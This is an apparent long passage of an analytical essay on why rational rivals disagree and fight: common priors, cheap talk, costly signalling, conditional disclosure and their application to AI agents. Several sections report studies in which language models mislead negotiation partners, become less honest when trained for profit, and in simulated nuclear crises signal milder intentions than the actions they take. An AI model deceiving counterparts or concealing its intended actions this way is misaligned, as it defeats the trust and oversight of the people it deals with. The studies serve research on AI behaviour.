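Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. On this view, upbringing and culture count as information too. Aaronson asks what made two people's priors differ. He argues that if it was their friends or kindergarten teachers, the two had the same prior before meeting those people, and what look like different priors are posteriors. But this argument assumes that the two once had the same prior, which those who allow different priors deny.

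Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, start from a constraint most people accept. Someone who changes their mind between noon and one o'clock without learning or forgetting anything seems irrational. Formally, though, the person at noon and the person at one o'clock are two agents. If agents may have any priors, almost any series of statements by one person counts as rational. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but still lets different people start from different priors has to explain why the constraint applies within a person but not between people.

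Cowen and Hanson also doubt that people are born with a separate opinion on everything they later dispute, since human DNA has too few bits to encode so many opinions. It could easily encode a belief that one reasons better than others, and random influences on each person's thinking would then produce endless disagreements. In a survey they cite, 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson object that a prior favoring oneself makes predictions depend on which person happens to be "me", when facts such as experience and intelligence should be enough.

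The best argument against different priors concerns where they come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines an agent that does not yet know which priors it and the others will get. This agent has a "pre-prior", q, covering both the world and the process that hands out priors. Hanson requires the agent's eventual prior to be what it would get by updating q on the priors handed out. For side 1 and any event E, this means that

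q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E),

where p₁ and p₂ now stand for the two sides' priors. Let E be a side 1 victory, to which side 1's prior gives 0.70 and side 2's gives 0.35. By the same rule, if the two sides had received each other's priors, side 1 would have had to put the chance of E at 0.35. So if side 1 thinks that a swap was equally likely whoever was going to win, it has a contradiction, because the chance of E cannot be both 0.70 and 0.35. It can keep its prior only by believing that whatever produced that prior was sensitive to who would win, and that the rival's prior adds nothing.

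Ordinary accounts of how people get their attitudes give little support for such a belief. If genes make one sibling more optimistic than another, the same laws of inheritance apply to both, and neither inherits optimism because it is warranted. Hanson's argument requires only that each agent's own beliefs be consistent with one another, not that the agents share a pre-prior.

A defender of personal priors can still reject the requirement. An agent can only use its own beliefs to judge how it came by them, and no chain of justification goes back forever. The argument also doesn't determine which prior two agents should share. But it gives a side that would fight over a difference in priors reason to explain why its own prior is better founded than its rival's.

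### Wars between sides with different theories

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, built different priors into a model of war. In their model, a war is a series of battles that randomly moves the balance back and forth, and the two sides disagree about who would win if they fought to the end. They argue that countries can watch the same new weapon being used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions because they have different ideas of how wars are won.

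A simplified example shows how fighting can end such a disagreement. Suppose side 1 begins as if it had won 9 battles out of 12, while side 2 begins as if side 1 had won 3 out of 12. Side 1 then puts its chance of winning the next battle at 0.75, and side 2 puts side 1's chance at 0.25. If they fight n battles and side 1 wins w of them, their estimates become (9 + w)/(12 + n) and (3 + w)/(12 + n). The gap between the estimates is 6/(12 + n), regardless of who wins the battles. If one more battle would decide who gets the whole prize, and each side would use up resources worth 0.1 of the prize by fighting it, no division satisfies both while the gap is above 0.2. After 18 battles the gap has fallen to 0.2, and they can settle.

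In the example, a longer war leaves a smaller gap at the start of the next dispute. This fits two of Smith and Stam's results. Later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, and if fighting breaks out again, it is likely to be shorter when the previous war was longer.

The mechanism works only if both sides agree on what a battle shows. If side 1 wins an early battle and takes this as a sign of its strength, while side 2 takes it as a sign that side 1 has used up its reserves, more fighting may increase their disagreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, examine the usual assumption that enough shared experience removes disagreement.

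Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, a draft of a reply they published in 2006, object that different priors explain too little. They compare saying that countries fight because their priors differ to saying that countries fight because they like to. They also argue that Smith and Stam gave up the common prior too soon, because private information can represent different world views. In one of their examples, six states are equally likely, A wins a war in states 1 and 2, and the true state is 2. A considers states 2, 5 and 6 possible, and B considers 2, 3 and 5 possible, so both put A's chance at 1/3. When both learn that the state is not 3, their estimates diverge, because A's stays at 1/3 while B's rises to 1/2.

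The example shows that people with a common prior can disagree after receiving the same news. It does not reproduce the disagreement in Smith and Stam's model, which survives when both sides know about it. In the example, if A announces 1/3 and B replies 1/2, A can rule out state 6, where B would have replied 0, and both then assign a probability of 1/2. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that a common prior still prevents rational rivals from knowingly making such a bet.

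Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, reply that their approach suits their question of how rational rivals who disagree might settle their differences through war. That is a fair defence of the model as an account of how wars end, but it leaves the initial disagreement unexplained. In the example above, the disagreement lasts only because neither side has a real record to show. If the 12 imaginary battles had been real, separate experience, the sides could have pooled their records, found 12 wins in 24, and agreed on 0.5 without fighting.

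### Flawed reasoning in place of different priors

One can also keep the common prior and attribute the disagreement to flawed reasoning. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that this makes no difference to the agents' choices. They call two games strategically equivalent if the games' states can be matched up so that each combination of actions gives each agent the same expected payoff in both. Every finite game between agents who share a prior but process information badly is equivalent to a game between perfect reasoners with different priors, and vice versa.

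Their earlier four-state example shows how the translation works. In state 1, side 1 considered states 1 and 2 possible and gave state 2 a probability of 3/5. It failed to notice that in state 2 it would have ruled out state 1. Now suppose that side 1 reasons perfectly but relies on a report, and that the report it gets in state 1 reads "A". Side 1's prior allows report A to arrive in state 2 as well, while side 2's prior allows it only in state 1. Side 1 again gives state 2 a probability of 3/5 and makes the same choices, but its mistake is now a wrong theory of what the report means. (The prior printed in the proof would exclude state 2 after this report, so it needs a small correction.)

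Fey and Ramsay go the other way by making two copies of every state, one for each side. They weight each side's copies by that side's beliefs. Each side is certain that the true state is one of its own copies, so whichever copy is the true state, one side has ruled it out.

This limits how far the equivalence can extend Fey and Ramsay's no-war result. They say that the result extends to different priors, but their theorem on flawed reasoning covers only agents that never rule out the true state. The result therefore extends only to priors that correspond to sufficiently mild flaws. Fey and Ramsay refer to other authors' work for the exact limits, and the drone example falls outside those limits.

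Fey and Ramsay call it largely a matter of taste whether to attribute the disagreement to different priors or to flawed reasoning. They prefer the second explanation because it gives a reason for the disagreement. An observer cannot tell from the sides' choices alone which explanation is right, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a fight. A mediator could point out what side 1 had overlooked if its reasoning was flawed, but not if it simply had a different prior.

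### Optimism that does not delay a deal

Two sides with different priors can still reach a settlement, even when both are very optimistic. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) studies two sides that can only make offers and wait. Their bargaining power depends on who will get to make offers and when, and each may be too confident that it will get to make them.

Suppose first that two sides can divide a prize worth 1 either today or tomorrow, that waiting reduces its value by a tenth, and that whoever makes the offer tomorrow can take everything. If each side is 80% sure that it will make that offer, each expects 0.8 of the prize tomorrow, which is worth 0.72 today. Together they want 1.44, which is more than the whole prize, so they cannot agree today.

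Now suppose there is no final date and, for every future date, each side remains 80% sure that it will make the offer. The side making tomorrow's offer can no longer take everything, because the other could refuse and wait for a chance to make its own offer. In a symmetric equilibrium, the side making the offer gets about 0.53 of the prize and the other about 0.47. Each side expects about 0.52 tomorrow, which is worth about 0.47 today. Together they want only about 0.94, less than the whole prize, so they can agree at once. They disagree as much as before about who will make the next offer, but making it is now worth only about 0.06 more than receiving it. Yildiz proves more generally that the sides agree immediately if they will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough.

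Optimism does cause delay when each side expects events to prove it right. Yildiz's later paper, *Waiting to Persuade*, considers two sides that have no private information, each of which believes it is in a strong position. Each therefore expects the other to change its mind as evidence arrives. Suppose that tomorrow will show which side is stronger, and that the stronger side will then get 0.8 of the prize and the weaker side 0.2. If each is 80% sure of being proved right, each expects 0.68, which is worth 0.61 today because a day's delay reduces the prize's value by a tenth. Neither will accept less than that today, and their demands add up to 1.22, more than the whole prize, so they wait. If the evidence were going to arrive so slowly that waiting would lose them more than either side hoped to gain, they would settle at once.

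Battles can play the same role as that evidence, so fighting in Smith and Stam's model is a violent way of waiting to persuade. Yildiz's reassuring result that persistent optimism is harmless is harder to apply to war. It holds because the sides in his model cannot fight, and neither can get anything without the other's agreement. In a war, a side that expects to win can attack without its rival's agreement.

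### Agreement without a common prior

A common prior requires agents to have agreed about everything before they learned anything. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, assume much less. They describe each agent by a list of statements of the form "if I learned this, my probabilities would be these", without deriving them all from a single starting distribution. Each agent's list must be consistent. For example, if one event lies inside another, the probabilities given the larger event must fit with those given the smaller one.

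They prove that two agents cannot disagree when their probabilities are common certainty (each is certain of them, certain that the other is, and so on) if three conditions hold:

- Each agent is certain of its own probabilities.
- If an agent is certain of something given what it has learned, that also counts as something it could learn.
- The agents have the same probabilities given the smallest event that contains the true state and that both could learn. Yang and Brandenburger call this local consistency.

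One of their examples has four states, a, b, c and d. Alice starts out certain that the state is a or b, and Bob starts out certain that it is c or d, so they have no common prior. But each would consider a and b equally likely after learning that the state is one of those two. If the state is a, both learn that it is a or b, and they agree that each has probability 1/2.

Another example shows that agents can start with the same prior and still have common certainty that they disagree. Alice and Bob both begin certain that the state is d, but it is really b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. Their prior gave zero probability to what they learned, so it did not constrain what they believed afterwards. Once Alice's and Bob's certainties count as things they could learn, both could learn "b or c", and they would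 draw different conclusions from it. Local consistency therefore has to hold after these certainties are included as well as before.

The theorem narrows the dispute about priors, because it allows rivals to disagree about situations they are not in. It does not help with the drone example, where both sides have the same information and still give different probabilities. Local consistency is a weaker form of Harsanyi's principle, and the theorem gives no reason to think real rivals satisfy it.

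Even people with a common prior can violate that principle if they update differently. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two policymakers share a prior of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 over three outcomes. A scientific panel then reports that the true probabilities are either 0.300, 0.375 and 0.325 or 0.335, 0.405 and 0.260. Each policymaker picks the set closer to the prior, but they measure closeness differently, so they pick different sets.

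### What a prior is for a trained model

Researchers use the word "prior" for several things in language models. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) uses it for a pull towards common answers. On a counting task, Meta's Llama 3 was highly accurate when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and scored 0% on most other lengths. This pull is closer to flawed processing than to a difference in starting beliefs, because the experiments suggest that the model can count some sequences but something steers it away from the right answer.

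Training can also produce something more like the prior in the theorems. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial languages, a new one for each training sequence. The model could then work out natural language from the text it was given. Its designers had chosen its expectations about what a language could be, and it updated them on that text. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) similarly treats models as predictors shaped by priors over the sources that generate their data. These are priors over sequences, and treating a model's forecast of a fight as the result of updating one of them requires a further assumption.

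Copies of one model seem the most likely agents to share a prior, because they have the same weights and so assign the same probabilities given the same text. If each copy's only private information is its context (the text it has been given), the copies satisfy the principle that agents with the same information assign the same probabilities. Hedoin proposes understanding the common prior as symmetric reasoning, which suits copies well. But the claim that copies share a prior is inferred from how the systems are built, and it could fail in two ways.

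A copy's answers in different contexts may not fit together as updates of any single distribution. The odds test from the hidden armies example could detect this. A researcher could tell some copies that they advise a strong side 1, others a weak side 1, others a strong side 2 and others a weak side 2, then ask each for its odds that the rival is strong. For each side, the researcher would divide the odds given by the strong side's advisers by the odds given by the weak side's advisers. If the two ratios differed, the copies' forecasts could not come from a common prior, despite their identical weights.

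A copy may also favour whichever side it works for. Two copies could have the same evidence and differ only in which side they have been told to advise. If each then gave its own side the better chance, they would be acting on the self-favouring priors that Cowen and Hanson criticise. Even copies that pass both tests may agree on a wrong forecast, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

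The case for a common prior is weaker for models from different developers. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) repeats the argument that a common prior is reasonable for people who have always had the same information, but recommends instead modelling how each agent acquires its prior. Developers' training data probably overlap a good deal without being identical. One could count the differences as private information, as Harsanyi would, but a model without information about its rival's training data cannot easily work out what to infer from the rival's forecast.

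Hanson's argument may apply more directly to models than to people, because developers can record how a model was made. If an AI agent knew that its confidence in one side came from the random numbers that set its initial weights, it would have no reason to think that this confidence had anything to do with which side was right. It would still need a way to choose a better prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a procedure that builds a common prior from the agents' current probabilities, in time polynomial in the number of agents and states. The procedure succeeds exactly when those probabilities are already consistent with a common prior, so it cannot reconcile agents whose priors really differ.

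## The view that rivals' forecasts are not credible

Two agents with a common prior can reach the same forecast by announcing their estimates to each other, if both report honestly. Rivals in a dispute have a reason to misreport. Fearon argues that each side wants to avoid a damaging fight but also wants good terms, and may get better terms by exaggerating its strength. The other side knows this, so it learns little from what its rival says.

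### Why a claim of strength reveals nothing

In the earlier example of the risk-return trade-off, country S offered a share of a prize to country D, which could accept or fight. D wins a war with probability 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. If S knew D's strength, it would offer 0.65 to a strong D and 0.15 to a weak one. Now let D announce its strength first, and suppose that S believes it. D's payoffs are then:

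| | D announces "strong" | D announces "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| D is strong | 0.65 | 0.65, by refusing 0.15 and fighting |
| D is weak | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A weak D would therefore announce that it was strong, and if S believed it, S would offer 0.65 whether D was strong or weak. S does better to ignore the announcement. If D is equally likely to be strong or weak, S goes back to offering 0.15, and war follows half the time, just as if D had said nothing.

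Economists call such statements cheap talk because making them carries no penalty and the listener cannot check them. Fearon proves a general version of the result. If the announcement does not affect either side's payoffs, and S does not choose its demand at random, then S makes the same demand whatever D announces, and the risk of war does not change.

Aumann's theorem still holds here. S puts D's chance of winning at 0.50 and a strong D puts it at 0.75, but S does not know D's estimate, so the two estimates are not common knowledge. D could make them common knowledge only by saying something that S had reason to believe.

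Fearon allows for exceptions. Cheap talk can affect the outcome of some other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a side is willing to negotiate seriously. Rivals that face each other often enough may also want to protect a reputation for honesty. But a side sometimes has reason to understate its position. It may hide a capability to avoid becoming vulnerable or spoiling a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

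The crisis of July 1914 shows how an honest warning can fail. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not stand by if Austria threatened Serbia or took military action against it. According to Fearon, such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Russia did fight, but it would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

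### Signals that cost something

An action can reveal strength or resolve if a side lacking that quality would not find the action worth copying. Fearon lists five common ways to back a claim by accepting a loss or the risk of one: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) compare losses that a side bears whatever happens next with losses it bears only if it backs down when challenged.

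Suppose a defender holds territory that a challenger might try to seize. A resolute defender values it at 1 and an irresolute one at 0.3. Either would win a war half the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.4. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.1 for a resolute defender and −0.25 for an irresolute one, which would rather give up the territory and get 0. A challenger that values the territory at 0.6 would gain 0.6 from an irresolute defender but lose 0.1 on average by fighting a resolute one.

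If military exercises cost the defender 0.35, an irresolute defender will not hold them, because it would be paying 0.35 to keep something worth 0.3. A resolute defender will, because keeping the territory in peace leaves it with 0.65 after paying for the exercises. The exercises therefore show that the defender is resolute, but it has to pay for them even if nobody was going to attack.

A public pledge to fight can deter a challenger with less loss to the defender. If breaking the pledge would lower the defender's payoff by 0.3, even an irresolute defender would rather fight and get −0.25 than back down and get −0.3. The challenger stays away, and the defender loses nothing by pledging. But a challenger that values the territory at 2 would attack anyway, and the pledge would make an irresolute defender fight when it would otherwise have backed down.

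A weak pledge carries a different risk. If breaking it would lower the defender's payoff by only 0.1, an irresolute defender may make the pledge and then back down. Challengers therefore have reason to test such pledges, and sometimes this leads to war with a resolute defender. Sawada and colleagues find that pledges lead to war at least as often as spending does, and more often in both of these cases.

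Slantchev and Tarar describe a form of costly signalling in which a side deliberately raises the danger of war. This works for a similar reason. Fearon explains that actions such as mobilising troops are convincing because a side that is willing to fight has less to fear from them.

Sawada and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. Before a state knows how resolute it will be in a future crisis, it commits to a rule that links its resolve to some visible action. It can still fight or back down, but it can no longer choose a misleading signal. The action therefore doesn't have to be expensive enough to deter imitators, and the smallest visible expense is enough. A state that is likely to be resolute can even commit to spending only when it is irresolute. War is no more likely than when states signal through ordinary spending.

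They suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. A developer could also build one into an AI agent before the agent learns anything about a particular dispute, but the rival would still need to verify that the agent was following the rule.

### When silence gives the weak away

Rivals can also provide proof. Suppose that D's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, that D can prove which it is, and that the two sides divide the prize according to S's estimate of that chance.

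1. If no D provides proof, S's estimate is 0.50 and every D gets half the prize. The strongest D can get 0.75 by proving its strength, so it does.
2. A D that stays silent must then have a chance of 0.25 or 0.50, which average 0.375. A D with a chance of 0.50 therefore does better by proving it.
3. Only the weakest D has nothing to gain from proof, so S can infer its strength from its silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, credit it to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Under a range of conditions, rivals that can prove what they know will act as if they had revealed everything. S draws its own conclusions from what D leaves out, so the process does not depend on D's honesty.

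Unravelling can stop if giving proof lowers D's payoff or if S is unsure whether D has any proof to give, since D may then be silent for reasons other than weakness. Unravelling also requires that D gain from being believed. When S makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a strong D gets 0.65 whether it proves its strength or goes to war, so even a slight drawback to giving proof would keep it silent.

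DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which the drawback is serious. D has a weak point in one of two places, and S does not know which. Inspectors assessing D's army would also find the weak point. Suppose that if S made a surprise attack on the weak point, S would gain 0.05 and D would lose 0.10, but if S attacked the wrong place, S would lose 0.08. S would lose 0.015 on average by guessing, so it would attack only after an inspection. A strong D that let the inspectors in would get 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, which is less than it expects from a war. It therefore refuses the inspection, S makes the low offer, and they fight.

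### Disclosure with conditions attached

Clifton describes the same problem with two pieces of information. An agent knows its own military strength, θ, which determines its chance of winning, p(θ). It also has a military technology, v, that it wants to keep secret from its rival. If it could prove θ without revealing v, unravelling would work as before. If proving θ also reveals v, the agent can disclose both only if the rival has committed to settle the dispute by a lottery that the agent wins with probability p(θ), and not to use its knowledge of v to do harm. If p(θ) is 0.7 and war would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.7 to it and war only 0.6. The rival also avoids its own losses from war.

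DiGiovanni and Clifton turn this idea into a game. Each agent submits a device, which is a binding rule for what the agent will reveal and do, depending on the other agent's device. In the equilibrium they construct, the devices work as follows:

1. If both agents submit the agreed device, each reveals its private information and they carry out the agreed settlement.
2. If one agent submits anything else, the other reveals nothing to it and takes whatever action holds it to the lowest payoff.

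Any outcome can be an equilibrium of this game if the agents' combined actions can produce it, using a random signal that both can see if necessary, and if every type of each agent expects at least as much from it as it could get under the punishment described in step 2. This is because an agent that submits a different device receives that punishment and so cannot gain.

The argument does not assume that agents gain nothing by lying. A weak D would benefit from passing for a strong one, but it has to reveal its true type to get the settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore conclude that an efficient equilibrium, in which nothing is wasted, is always available. This isn't true if agents can only make promises, or can only disclose information unconditionally.

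In the example with the weak point, the two countries could agree that a strong D gets 0.70, a weak D gets 0.20, and S does not attack the weak point. If each type is equally likely, everyone gains:

| | Strong D | Weak D | S, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.65, after a war | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

If S refused to commit, D could reveal nothing and fight, which would leave S with 0.40 on average.

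This answers both worries about the informal proposal for advance promises and inspections. Every type of agent submits the same device, so submitting it does not reveal that there is anything to find. The device also, by assumption, binds the rival to its promise.

The theorem does not show that agents will choose the efficient equilibrium. In this example, war in every case also meets the theorem's two conditions, since each side then gets exactly what it could get by fighting. The agents also have to settle on one of many efficient divisions.

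DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a computer program that acts as the device. Earlier programs of this kind often cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. Theirs runs the other agent's program to check whether it would cooperate. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of u.

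### Obstacles to disclosure

An agent that shares its code must show that this code governs its behaviour. A rival that reads the code may also find the private information in it before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other. If a copy tries to send anything that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This protects the private information, but it doesn't prove that the copy in the box matches the agent outside. Separately trained neural networks may also be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers have worked together.

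Clifton suggests that it may be impossible to summarise what makes a very complex agent willing to fight. A rival could then find out only by simulating how the agent would act in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. The rival may also be unable to tell whether the information it receives is the information the agent relies on.

Even if these tools are possible, AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Building a more transparent successor could also be slow, and an agent that built one might fall behind its rivals. Clifton thinks these pressures are most likely early in a race between several advanced systems, when a mistake could do lasting damage.

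Proof of strength also requires some way to measure strength. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that strength would be unusually hard to measure in a war between AI systems and people. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of victory. No such war has happened, and one might be fought largely over information and control of the internet. Weapons that kill people may not affect machines. AI systems are also hard to interpret, can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and make decisions much faster than people.

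Goldstein acknowledges that both sides could find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But people and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, and people may be overconfident. Bluffing may also have more effect when the outcome is already so uncertain. Some of these points, such as the difference between people and AI systems, do not apply to a conflict between two AI systems. But weak benchmarks and the lack of a track record still make it harder for an agent to prove θ, even if it wants to.

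Disclosure would in any case remove only one cause of conflict. Clifton divides the ways in which rational agents can end up in a conflict that is costly for all of them into six:

- They have private information and cannot or will not disclose it.
- They cannot commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They cannot divide the prize and have no way to allocate it at random.
- A peaceful equilibrium exists, but they play a worse one.
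- They fail to coordinate, for example because each has committed to demands that the other will not accept.
- At least one fears that its rival would punish cooperation.

The first four can occur even when each agent correctly predicts the other's strategy, while the last two come from uncertainty about it. Clifton considers the sixth implausible but takes incompatible commitments seriously, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what its rival has committed to. More credible commitments could make matters worse by encouraging threats. The list leaves out agents that fighting does not make worse off, such as one that simply wants to harm its rival.

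### Whether AI agents misrepresent what they know

Experiments with language models can test several parts of this argument separately: whether agents misrepresent their position, whether rivals believe them, and whether true information leads to better deals.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested negotiations in which the buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low and the seller did not. A high-demand buyer can gain by passing for a low-demand one, because the seller will then ask for less. Nine models took part in 9,840 negotiations across the whole study. Liang and Xu classified the reasoning in each turn of the main negotiations. On average, high-demand buyers imitated the other type in 13.8% of turns, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. High-demand buyers tried to signal their true type in 21.9% of turns, compared with 64.7% for low-demand buyers.

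Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the models did not follow it closely. High-demand buyers imitated least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they would imitate most.

In one bargaining experiment, listeners were more trusting than the two-type argument implies. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some conditions, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated how honest the informed agent was about its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, so the informed agents mostly misled without quite lying. On a similar scale for trust, the uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69, slightly above the midpoint.

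The misleading claims did not lead to better deals. In every model, the uninformed side got the larger share, partly because it opened with tough offers while the informed side conceded more. But training a model for profit can make it dishonest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gains in one role, it got better deals in that role and its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller.

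In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), senders could mix claims that a receiver could check, at a cost, with claims that it could not check. As the scope for checking changed, the senders changed how they misled the receiver, shifting between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out. Models that were good at persuading were often poor at judging what others told them.

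### Signals and actions in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared what models announced with what they did in simulated nuclear crises. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides independently chose a public signal of their intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

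Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini in 50%. Claude's record depended on the stakes:

| Severity of Claude's action | Matched the signal | Milder than the signal | More severe than the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Fearon's main worry is that a side will claim to be more willing to fight than it is. In the more dangerous turns, Claude instead announced less than it went on to do, which looks more like hiding an attack than bluffing for better terms. Sorting the turns by the severity of the action exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because the more severe an action is, the more possible signals are milder than it.

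Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and the use of weapons. The few successes involved models that had already carried out earlier threats, which fits the idea that opponents respond to actions rather than words. GPT-5.2 had a different problem in games without a deadline. It signalled restraint and acted accordingly, so its opponents believed it and escalated.

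Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini that did not trust each other reached the nuclear level in the first turn. Each pairing played only one game, so the results are weak evidence that credibility sped up the conflict.

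The crises do not directly test bargaining theory. Payne told the models what kind of leader they were playing and described one leader as unpredictable. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so better information might not have produced a settlement.

### What true information does to bargaining

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues removed the problem of credibility by giving agents true information about each other. They tested ten models, mostly with copies of the same model on both sides.

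In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about a price. They knew only that some price would benefit both (coarse information) or knew each other's exact limits (full information). Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split of the gains. In six-message games, full information raised the average score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

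Sometimes full information led to more deals but less equal ones. When Grok 4.7 had six messages, full information raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average score of its deals from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. This fits Fearon's argument that shared information makes deals easier to find, since his model predicts agreement rather than fairness.

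An auction produced a result that fits this view less well. Three buyers and three sellers each simultaneously named one price, which they could not revise. They knew either how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost (coarse information) or the exact figures (full information). Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the maximum gains with coarse information but 64.1% with full information. For copies of Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With full information, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides did not happen.

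These agents knew a deal was possible but failed to reach one because each tried to take too much of the gain. Their failure is closer to the incompatible demands in Clifton's taxonomy than to a problem of private information. Since no agent could make a second offer, the result may not apply to rivals that can keep talking.

Who receives the information also matters. In another game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. Giving the agents full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When Erdogan and colleagues instead gave full information to a mediator, which proposed exchanges for both agents to accept or reject, the outcomes were close to the best possible. With such a mediator, rivals could avoid revealing their secrets to each other, but they would have to trust it, and it would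 need a way to check what they told it.

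## How much communication and computation agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that honest agents with a common prior will agree after a finite number of announcements, though this is little help to two rivals if the number is enormous. Aaronson found that the conversation can be fairly short, but that working out what to say in it can be extremely hard. He had expected the length of the conversation to explain why honest, rational people go on disagreeing.

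### How long the conversation lasts

Suppose each side has n bits of private information about a fight. To agree exactly, they may have to tell each other all of it. Aaronson requires only ε-agreement with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε-agreement means that their estimates of side 1's chance of winning differ by at most ε. If the sides take turns announcing their current estimates, they reach this level of agreement after at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however large n is.

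The proof tracks the average of an agent's squared estimate over all states, weighted by the common prior. An agent that knows nothing gives the same middling estimate in every state. As it learns more, its estimates move closer to 0 or 1, which raises the average.

1. Suppose A has just announced its estimate. B's new estimate now takes account of A's number as well as B's own information.
2. The average square of B's estimate is therefore higher than that of A's, by exactly the average squared gap between the two.
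3. If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε².
4. The same thing happens when B replies. Since the average square can never exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) increases of this size.

In the earlier nine-state example, A's first estimate is 1/3 in states 1 to 6 and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is 2/27. After B hears it, B's estimate is 1/2 in states 1 to 4 and 0 elsewhere, and the average square rises to 3/27. After B replies, A's estimate is 1/3 in states 1 to 3, 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere, and the average square rises to 4/27. A's next announcement brings B to the same estimates, and the average square stops rising.

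The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the common prior, so before they start talking, both sides give themselves at least that chance of reaching ε-agreement. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, they may be in one of the states that are rare under the prior, where the conversation takes much longer.

Aaronson also counts the agents as agreeing if their estimates are close at any point, even if the next message would move the estimates apart. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies lasting agreement, in which the agreed action never changes again. It gives cases where reaching lasting agreement takes so many rounds that the agents could tell each other everything they know in far fewer bits. Rivals could avoid this by signing a settlement as soon as their estimates are close, although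 an offer to sign is also a message that may change those estimates.

### Cheap fights need closer agreement

Let a and b be side 1's and side 2's estimates of the chance that side 1 wins. Side 2 puts its own chance at 1 − b, so the chances the two sides give themselves sum to 1 + a − b. A bargaining range remains as long as a − b is no more than c₁ + c₂, the combined cost of fighting. The sides can therefore set ε equal to that cost.

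| Combined cost of fighting (ε) | 1/(δε²) when δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 |

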